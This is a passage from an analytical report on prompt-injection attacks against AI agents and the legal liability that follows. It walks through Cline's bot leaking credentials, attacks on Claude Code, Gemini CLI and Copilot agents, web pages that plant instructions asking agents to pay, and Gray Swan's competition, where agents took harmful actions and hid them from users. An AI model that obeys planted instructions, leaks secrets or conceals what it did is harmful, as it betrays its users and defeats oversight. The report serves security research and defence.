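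Cline could reply that its bot came close to that description. On GitHub, the bot could only read the code and write to issues. The danger came from its ability to run commands with access to a shared cache, which someone considering only GitHub permissions could overlook. Anthropic may also have weakened its own warning. According to Tenki, which sells its own code-reviewing product, Anthropic's example of an issue-sorting job used the open setting, and other projects copied it. There is no public evidence that Cline did. If it did, its position would resemble that of a deployer who copied the sample configuration for Anthropic's Git server and trusted a boundary that did not work.

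Even so, the case against Cline is stronger than the case against Anthropic. Cline now describes the arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that anyone could run commands on the machine. The company was also in the best position to stop the attack at each later stage. If Bargury's dates are right, Cline had almost four weeks between the report and the theft, and its eventual fix took half an hour. It then had another week, between the anonymous claim and the release, to find the live credential. In a negligence claim, Cline could hardly argue that these precautions were too burdensome.

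The unauthorised release came eight days after Khan's article, but the attack that Bargury found came 12 days before it. On Bargury's account, the thief learned the method from Khan's public test copy, so Khan should be criticised for not keeping that copy private rather than for publishing the article. The article got the bot removed after five weeks of private messages had failed.

Cline would also struggle to argue that the thief's crime was unforeseeable, because Khan had reported the weakness to it in January. The users only installed an official release, so there is little to blame them for. Cline would have more trouble if it sued Anthropic for its own losses, because a court would weigh Cline's carelessness as contributory fault.

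### Three more agents, and no public advisory

Products from much larger companies had the same combination of weaknesses as Cline's badly configured bot. On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three of them, and ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. The three were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for security problems; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles issues and routine coding; and GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code in response to issues assigned to it. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped Guan with the work on Gemini CLI Action and Copilot.

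In each case Guan planted instructions in text that outsiders can post on GitHub. The agent found keys and other credentials on the machine it ran on and posted them back to GitHub, where he could read them. The Anthropic and Google agents could start automatically when an outsider posted something. Copilot needed a person to assign it the issue, but the page that person saw did not display the planted instructions. Guan also got past three extra protections that GitHub had added to Copilot, which filtered credentials, scanned its output for them and restricted its network connections.

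All three companies accepted the findings and paid bounties for the reports. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* includes Guan's later assessment of the Anthropic and Google fixes.

| Agent | Bounty | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one program that the attack had used and added to its documentation | The agent still had more tools than a code review needs |
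| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Google added protective wording to the model's standing instructions | The agent kept the same tools |
| GitHub Copilot agent | $500 | GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the flaw an "architectural limitation" | GitHub was still looking for ways to restrict access to credentials |

Guan believes his attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, though he did not try to defeat the fix completely. He compares an agent to a new employee, who should get only the tools and secrets the job requires. Anthropic and Google instead left their agents with broad powers and tried to stop particular abuses of those powers.

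The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies issued a CVE or a public advisory. (Microsoft owns GitHub.) Many organisations use automatic scanners that check their software against the CVE catalogue, and these will not detect a flaw that has no entry. Some organisations also stay on a fixed version of a program so that updates do not disrupt their work. Without an advisory, they have no particular reason to update, and their security staff may never learn that somebody has demonstrated an attack.

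The companies were not entirely silent. Anthropic warns in the introduction to Claude Code Security Review that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and recommends that a maintainer approve outsiders' contributions before the agent reads them. But a notice in the documentation mostly reaches people who are setting the product up, since someone who installed it a year earlier is unlikely to read the page again. Guan acknowledges that GitHub's default settings protect many projects by withholding secrets from jobs that run on code changes proposed from an outsider's copy of a repository.

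The Next Web suggests that companies lack an established procedure for such disclosures because prompt injection comes from the model's behaviour and can only be partly fixed. That may explain why they hesitate to issue a CVE, which people associate with a fault in code and a version that fixes it, but it is a weak reason to say nothing. Deployers most need a warning when no complete fix exists, because they can then protect themselves only by limiting what the agent can reach.

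Some flaws in these products are ordinary bugs that a new version can fix. Microsoft found one in Claude Code Action, the software that Cline had used. When outsiders could start the agent, Anthropic automatically removed secrets from the environment in which it ran commands. But the separate file-reading tool lacked this protection, so a planted instruction could still get at a secret. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, Anthropic fixed it by 5 May, and Microsoft published the details a month later. A deployer who had relied on the protection could not reasonably have known about the gap until Microsoft published the details, but could then check whether its version included the fix.

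Deployers also had to expect real attackers. Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several companies. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that Anthropic rated another group of flaws in its GitHub software 7.8 and said attackers had exploited some variants before those variants became public.

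Microsoft advises deployers never to let one automated job combine three things: text from strangers, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. Cline's bot clearly had the first and third. It could reach the most valuable secrets indirectly, through the cache and a different job, so a deployer who checked only the bot's own permissions might have thought it followed this advice.

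A harder question for Anthropic is whether it should have published an advisory before Cline launched its bot on 21 December 2025. The Next Web reports that Guan told Anthropic about his attack in October and that it paid him in November. Anthropic therefore knew before the launch that an outsider could steal credentials through one of its agents on GitHub, while Cline had only the general warning in the documentation. An advisory would have described a different Anthropic product, though one with much the same weakness. A claimant alleging failure to warn would also have to show that Cline would have acted on the advisory, but Cline left a report about its own bot unanswered for 39 days.

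## Instructions hidden in public web pages

An instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that opens the page, whereas the Cline attacker targeted one company's bot. The person who planted the instruction may never learn which agents opened the page. Published accounts of such instructions often conflate four claims: that somebody planted an instruction, that an agent read it, that the agent obeyed, and that somebody lost money as a result. A person suing over a lost payment would have to prove all four. Searches of the live web have so far proved little more than that people plant such instructions.

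### How common planted instructions are

The most careful count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). After sorting the matches with rules and manual review, they counted 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and these pages were on only 285 hosts.

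The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions, which they sorted by aim. One instruction can have several aims.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
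| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The disruptive group includes 157 instructions containing commands, some of them meant to delete files or databases. None of the categories covers payments.

About half of the 15,387 instructions are in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in a header as genuine, reasonably assuming that such phrases would rarely appear there by accident. But an agent that receives only the text of a page doesn't see its headers, so many of these instructions may never have been read.

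In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted 81% of the instructions. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, had planted 18%, and commenters 2%. The attack people usually picture, in which an outsider slips text into somebody else's website, is therefore fairly rare. Because most of the instructions came from site operators, a victim could sometimes identify the person responsible. But many of these operators are hardly attackers, since they only want AI systems to leave their material alone.

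Google searched Common Crawl too and published its findings on 23 April 2026. It scanned several monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match seemed out of place, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, harmless requests to add context to AI summaries, promotion of businesses, and attempts to turn AI readers away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and several sites had instructions meant to make an agent delete its user's files. Google thought most of the people who wrote the instructions were individuals experimenting or playing jokes, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

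Google also reported that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for the varying size of the snapshots.

Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the pages where they had found planted instructions. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time. This shows that planted instructions last, but it doesn't show whether they have become more common, because the sample included only pages that still had one in October 2025 and missed any site that had already removed its own.

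### Ten payloads, twelve cases

Security companies have published more alarming examples, and three of these companies sell products that detect or block such attacks. Google isn't neutral either, since it develops models and agents.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint describes ten websites containing injected instructions, which his team found by searching for four phrases. He doesn't say how many pages the team searched, so the ten cases don't show how common the problem is. Two of the instructions were meant to make an agent pay somebody, one to make it delete files, one to make it give out a secret key, and one to send it to a site's administration page. The other five were meant to promote a site or its author, or to spoil the model's answer.

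Some of these instructions look like games. The request for a key also includes the word "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, and another instruction has the label "AI funnies" beside it. Sewani reads that label as a disguise, but a joke seems at least as likely. He concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", although his only evidence is the text on the pages.

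He also takes repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their instructions, but say their data does not show coordination. People copying a popular joke would also produce repeated wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

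Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published twelve cases in March 2026. Four tried to get an agent to spend money, through a subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a transfer of $5,000. Others promoted a fake betting site, sought a company's contact details or told hiring software that a candidate was extremely well qualified. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports that, of all the instructions in the data its systems collected, 28.6% sought irrelevant output, 14.2% the destruction of data, and 9.5% approval from an AI content moderator. It gives no total, so the 14.2% could represent three cases or three hundred. Unit 42 based its severity ratings on what an instruction's author wanted to happen, so a crude order to delete a database rates "critical" however unlikely it is to work.

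The main example in Unit 42's article is a page selling supposed military glasses, which contains 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass" in a heading, but later says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad checker in actual use.

These companies' totals overlap, so adding them together would count some cases twice. The page with the $5,000 request is among both Forcepoint's ten and Unit 42's twelve, and the shoe shop also appears in a report by a third company, Zscaler.

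### Sites that ask an agent to pay

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in early July 2026, describes the case closest to ordinary crime, a site that posed as the documentation for a programming library. Its creator had filled it with search terms so that an agent seeking help with the library would find it. Text hidden from human visitors presented a small payment, by card or in cryptocurrency, as a routine step in getting a software licence. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. The same person or group had ten projects on GitHub leading to similar sites.

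A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official DeBank site and rank it first. The instructions included no request for money, but a person who trusted an agent's recommendation might have used a fraudulent service.

Zscaler then built an agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and sent it to the first site in a sealed test environment. The agent made the payment when running on 4 of the 26 models tested. Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", but no real money moved in the test. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received real payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier frauds.

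Zscaler identified no victim, but others who summarised the report claimed a loss. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the two campaigns resulted "in financial losses" and that the harm was "realized, not just potential". This entry is AI-generated and comes from the same automated monitor that had classed the Git server's flaws as an incident.

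There may still have been victims. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the attackers asked for only $1 to $5 so that the payments would avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people set for their agents. If so, many victims would never notice the charge, and few would think it worth suing over.

### What a search for phrases misses

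Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all began by searching for known injection phrases. This catches a lot of harmless text, because security writers quote the same phrases to explain the attack. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their matches in Common Crawl, and Google says most of what a simple search finds is educational. Unit 42's article would probably match too, because it quotes several planted instructions and opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow them.

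The same method misses instructions in other languages, inside images, or in encoded text. The page selling military glasses used several such disguises, including invisible characters and words split across different parts of the page. An operator can also show an instruction only to visitors that appear to be AI agents, so the archived copy does not contain it. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, where many agents work. For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

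A more serious gap is that a search for orders to ignore earlier instructions could easily have missed Zscaler's payment site, which presented the payment as a normal part of the job.

This also weakens the common finding that attackers are unsophisticated. In the academic sample, 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task, but many of the team's search phrases were of that kind. A skilled attacker would avoid wording that every scanner looks for, so the searches are much better evidence about pranksters than about professional criminals.

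### From planted text to proven loss

The table shows how far each piece of research gets.

| Source | Planted | Read by an agent | Obeyed | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 instructions | Only in their own tests | Under 2% of test runs, all on summaries of pages | No evidence |
| Google | Yes, but no total | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Sewani | Ten sites | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
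| Unit 42 | Twelve cases described | No evidence | No confirmed success against ad checkers | No evidence |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | Only by its own test agent | By 4 of 26 models in the payment test | Payments to the wallet, but for different amounts |

Deployed agents sometimes follow instructions written by strangers. Cline's bot probably did, though the instructions were in a GitHub issue aimed at that bot. Very few financial losses have been publicly documented, and none of these five sources identifies anyone who lost money because of an instruction hidden in a web page.

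The clearest loss on record came from the social network X. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, on 4 May 2026 a user reportedly asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot, an automated cryptocurrency trader. The message was an order to transfer funds. Bankrbot reportedly carried it out, sending tokens then worth about $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok (another report put the value at $150,000). According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, a developer at Bankr, the company behind the bot, said that 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave a loss of about $40,000 at the higher valuation.

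This was only partly an indirect injection. The attacker spoke to Grok directly, but Bankrbot, which served Grok's account, received the order through Grok. It's also unclear who suffered the loss. The developer said Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. The AI Incident Database lists holders of the token among those allegedly harmed. A court would have to decide whose money it was before anyone could recover it.

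There may be more losses than are publicly known. When an agent is allowed to spend money, a payment prompted by a stranger's instructions looks much like one the user wanted. Telling them apart usually requires a record of the pages the agent read, which an ordinary user may not have.

### When companies could have known

Although these searches found no victims, they matter in law because dated public reports help show what a company could have foreseen at the time. Courts generally ask whether the company could have foreseen the kind of harm, rather than its exact details.

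Greshake and colleagues showed in February 2023 that the attack was possible, but evidence that people were trying it came later. Khodayari and colleagues cite Vladislav Tushkanov's 2024 article *Indirect prompt injection in the real world*, about how people were manipulating language models in practice. They also found from archived copies that 5,672 of the pages they studied already contained planted instructions around October 2024, though this does not prove that any company knew about them.

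Foreseeability also depends on the type of harm. Before Unit 42 reported the scam advertisement in December 2025, the known examples from real websites mostly concerned flattering reviews, job applications and attempts to keep AI systems out, which Unit 42 itself described as low-impact. Its March 2026 article added cases involving purchases, money transfers and the deletion of data. A company that launched a shopping agent in 2024 could plausibly say that nobody had yet reported a web page designed to make an agent spend money, but that argument is very weak from March 2026 onward.

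Some companies' own statements also show what they knew. In April 2026 Google described its continuing work to find new indirect injection attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its office software. Later that month it wrote that it expected attacks on the web to grow in scale and sophistication. After that, Google could hardly claim that an attack was a surprise. Zscaler's July report gave Google and Meta more specific notice, because it named two of Google's Gemini models and two of Meta's Llama models as the four that had paid.

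A small business that deploys another company's agent may have no security staff and no reason to read Zscaler's blog. That strengthens the case for expecting the agent's maker to pass on the warning or build in a safe default.

Defendants can use the same research. If only one page in 124,000 contains an instruction, and most of those instructions are jokes or requests to stay away, a company could argue that the risk did not justify expensive precautions. But an average over the whole web understates the danger to an agent that follows search results, since the attackers Zscaler described had worked to get their site to the top of those results. Some precautions are also inexpensive. For example, an assistant maker could require the user's approval before the agent pays anyone new, which would guard even against the $3 charges that fall below a spending limit.

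## A public competition: how often agents obey planted instructions

Web searches can show that people plant instructions, but measuring how often agents obey them requires attacking agents deliberately and counting the results. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, held a public competition to do this, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times.

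Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Anthropic had proposed the competition, and its models did best. Participants could not see which model they were attacking, so they could not favour one, but the companies helped decide what the competition tested.

### What counted as a success

The agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare and finance in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard in 8. In every scenario, the user asked for something ordinary, and the participant could write one part of what the agent would read, such as the body of an email. The participant had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action closely related to its task. For example, the participant had to get an assistant checking for urgent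 mail to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user would miss the deadline.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final answer concealed the attack from the user. The researchers required concealment because users tend to read only that answer. Seven scenarios used only the program's check, so concealment did not count in them, and two used only the language model's score.

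Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off their filters, so it was testing models rather than finished products, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The concealment rule lowered the rates, though, because an attack counted as failed if the agent did the damage and then mentioned it.

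### Results by model and setting

Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5%. Two smaller Claude models had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were a warm-up) and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37.

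Agents obeyed planted instructions most often in tool use, at 4.8%, followed by computer use at 3.1% and coding at 2.5%. The coding scenarios came from records of real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that these were more like the models' safety training material. If so, the differences between settings partly reflect how Gray Swan built the scenarios.

For a claimant, the rate of harmful actions matters more than the headline rate, because someone whose files are gone has lost them whether or not the agent mentioned it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment test in about 53% of those cases, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%. The same arithmetic for Opus 4.5 implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. These figures may be low, because the judges assessed only the attempts that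 participants chose to submit. Concealment still matters for contributory fault, since a user who sees no sign of trouble can hardly be careless for failing to react.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. That helps claimants, because developers control training.

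### Attacks that carried over to other models

Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. More than half worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, compared with 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen worked on Opus. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

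An attack that works on the strongest model therefore also threatens other companies' customers. Gray Swan gave the complete set of attacks to the British and American government institutes, but it gave each company only the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. A company whose model was easy to attack may never have received the attacks on Opus 4.5, even though many of them would have worked on its product. It could still foresee the danger from the published transfer rates.

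### From one attempt to many

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

This formula assumes the attempts are independent, meaning each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. The competition's rates would then grow as follows.

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
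|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.2% (all models together) | 28% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An attacker would have an even chance of success after 8 attempts on Gemini and 139 on Opus 4.5.

The assumption is too pessimistic for long series of attempts. In a different Gray Swan test, which used stronger attacks, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred. Tasks vary widely in how hard they are to attack, so an attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard one. However, an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

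The expected number of victims is easier to calculate than the chance of at least one, because it doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are independent. If someone sends the same email to a thousand people whose agents each have a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is five. A real attacker would know less about each agent than the participants did, so the actual number would probably be lower.

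### Newer models and different tests

The models in the competition are now about a year old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results on a later version of Gray Swan's benchmark, which has 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within fifteen attempts, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures describe the previous version.

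Anthropic also ran tests of its own on Fable 5.1, and the results varied enormously.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Source of the attacks | Success per attempt, no injection filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Past competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Computer use | A program that improves its attacks by trial and error | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | Attacks first developed on an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
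| Coding | The same kind of program | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger test | A version of the program with longer training | 56.87% | 12.80% |

For the coding tests, Gray Swan had trained the attacking program on the same scenarios used in the tests, and the program got 200 attempts at each. Anthropic regards the last row as a stress test rather than a forecast. But a company that quoted only the first row would give a very misleading picture of the same product.

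The high coding rates come from an older model, Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic passes a request when a classifier suspects that it involves hacking. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attacks that it handled itself, but these were not a random sample, because the classifier had diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. The safeguard against misuse thus left users more exposed to injection. A claimant would sue over the product as sold, which includes both models.

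OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model a robustness score of 97.13% against indirect injection in October, compared with 99.99% against direct injection. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap between direct and indirect attacks for an earlier model. When VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents earlier in 2026, only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one type of connection to outside data, and Google published no injection test.

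Independent researchers have also found low rates, including Khodayari and colleagues' figure of under 2%. But the instructions they took from real web pages were mostly crude, whereas the competition's came from people working for prize money. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, a security company that gains from such a result, describes it as the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

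These numbers can be used to compare models fairly only if the models faced the same attacks under the same conditions. Opus 4.5 had attack success rates of 0.5%, 2.5% and 4.7% in three Gray Swan tests, because the first counted every attempt by the public, the second reran attacks that had already beaten some model, and the third used particularly strong ones. Results also depend on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding test, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Tests also differ in whether filters are on, whether the model reasons before acting, whether the agent must hide the act, and whether the percentage refers to attempts or to scenarios.

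### The main defences and their limits

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models so that the company could find and fix weaknesses before wider release. OpenAI built it partly because the common tests had become too easy for its latest models. Training works best against attacks that people or programs have already found. In Anthropic's coding tests, a better attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. Participants in the competition also successfully attacked SecAlign-70B, a model Meta had entered and had trained specifically to resist injection.

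Filters are separate programs that check for attacks before they do harm. Anthropic uses one to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and some products add a second that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that a small, cheap filter may miss a disguised instruction that the larger model can decode, while a filter as powerful as the model makes every request slower and more expensive. In the stronger coding test, the filter on tool results cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. The attacker had practised on earlier Claude models and did not adapt to the current product, as a determined criminal would.

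A more ambitious defence separates trusted instructions from untrusted data by design. In one version, a model given only the user's request writes the plan. A second model, with no tools, reads the outside text and can only fill in blanks in that plan. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against fixed rules. In the apartment search, the first model would plan to compare rents and book a viewing of the best match, and the second would extract the rent from each listing. The owner's hidden line could make the second model report a false rent, but it could not add a step that sends the user's address book to a stranger.

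An agent that has to settle its plan before reading anything is less flexible, because it cannot do a job such as "deal with whatever this email asks for". The Record reports that David C pointed to one proposed solution whose author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. They would have protected Cline, whose bot did not need to run commands to sort issues. They are less useful when the harmful action is part of the agent's job, as it deliberately was in the competition's scenarios. An email assistant probably needs permission to mark messages as read, and a coding agent needs permission to change code, which also lets it insert a security hole.

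Human approval can stop such an action if the person sees and understands what the agent is about to do. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that users can find an attack in the long record of an agent's steps. In Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot, the person who assigned the task to the agent could not see the planted instructions. People who have to approve dozens of harmless steps may also stop reading them. Anthropic's coding assistant now defaults to "auto mode", in which a classifier judges potentially dangerous tool calls. The classifier replaces the judgment of tired users, but it can also make mistakes.

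### Whether anyone can fix it

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never go away completely. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate powers that someone tricks into misusing them. He also warns that no security product can remove the risk, so organisations have to manage it through how they design and run their systems.

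Recent progress has made some observers more hopeful. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later he titled a blog post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, after Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

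That headline is now out of date. In September, Anthropic tested Opus 5 against a new set of browser attacks, which succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without filters. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the model's failure rate within fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Gray Swan had added new attacks and the September test sent some requests to an older model. Still, a low score can quickly become outdated when attackers change their methods. With all of Anthropic's filters on, Opus 5 resisted every browser attack in September, but no failures in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with failure in up to about 2.7% of similar ones.

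People who favour system design as a defence accept much of the pessimists' case. Dziemian and colleagues argue that training alone will not be enough, since the same attacks work on models from many companies, and they call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next. On this view, a model need not recognise every planted instruction, because a fooled model still could not take a forbidden action. The remaining disagreement is about how much useful work an agent can do within such limits. An agent with a narrow job, like sorting issues, can probably still do most of it. For a general assistant that reads a person's mail and acts on it, nobody has yet shown a design that is safe without making the assistant less useful.

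### What the numbers could prove in court

Many US courts require claimants in design-defect cases to show that a safer design existed. To do so, a claimant would look for a test of the same product with and without a defence, and Anthropic's coding results come close to that. In the stronger test, filters reduced the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, so they stopped about 77% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If an assistant maker had left out such filters, a court could find that they would more likely than not have prevented the loss. For another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on, the same calculation gives only 19%, so the claim would probably fail. Both figures apply only if the real attack resembled those in the test, which the claimant would have to show.

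Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence against a developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 17 times as often as Opus 4.5, so a more resistant model was possible at the time, but Google may not have been able to build one because Anthropic does not share all its training methods with competitors. The comparison is stronger evidence against a deployer, who could have chosen another model.

A defendant could not prove that no safer design existed just by pointing out that participants beat all 13 models, because Gray Swan had switched off the filters and did not test designs that separate instructions from data. The results also make it hard for a producer to rely on the EU's state-of-knowledge defence, which would require arguing that the weakness could not have been discovered.

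A model developer can cite the NCSC's pessimism to explain why its model was not immune, but a claimant can reply that anyone who knew the weakness was permanent should not have given the agent the power to do serious damage. David C's advice not to use language models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk has been public since December 2025.

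## The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability on manufacturers for certain kinds of harm caused by their defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product, which had previously been in doubt.

The new rules cover products that a company places on the EU market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the original wording was "after December 9". Since the old directive still applies only to products from before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. The Git server's flaws and Cline's unauthorised release came too early for the new rules, so they can only illustrate how the rules would work.

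An older product can come under the directive if its maker changes it enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) opens with numbered recitals, which explain the articles and help courts interpret them. Under recital 40, a product that its maker substantially modifies through a software update counts as newly supplied from the date of the change. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new one.

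An assistant on sale since 2025 could meet that test if an update in 2027 let it delete files. A routine change of model is harder to classify. It alters the assistant's performance, but the maker probably expected to make such changes, and the new model may be safer.

### Which countries have passed the law

The directive takes effect through national laws, which each member state must have in force by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since finished. *Neue Produkthaftung*, by the Austrian app developer Januschewsky (2026), reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's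 draft on 4 December.

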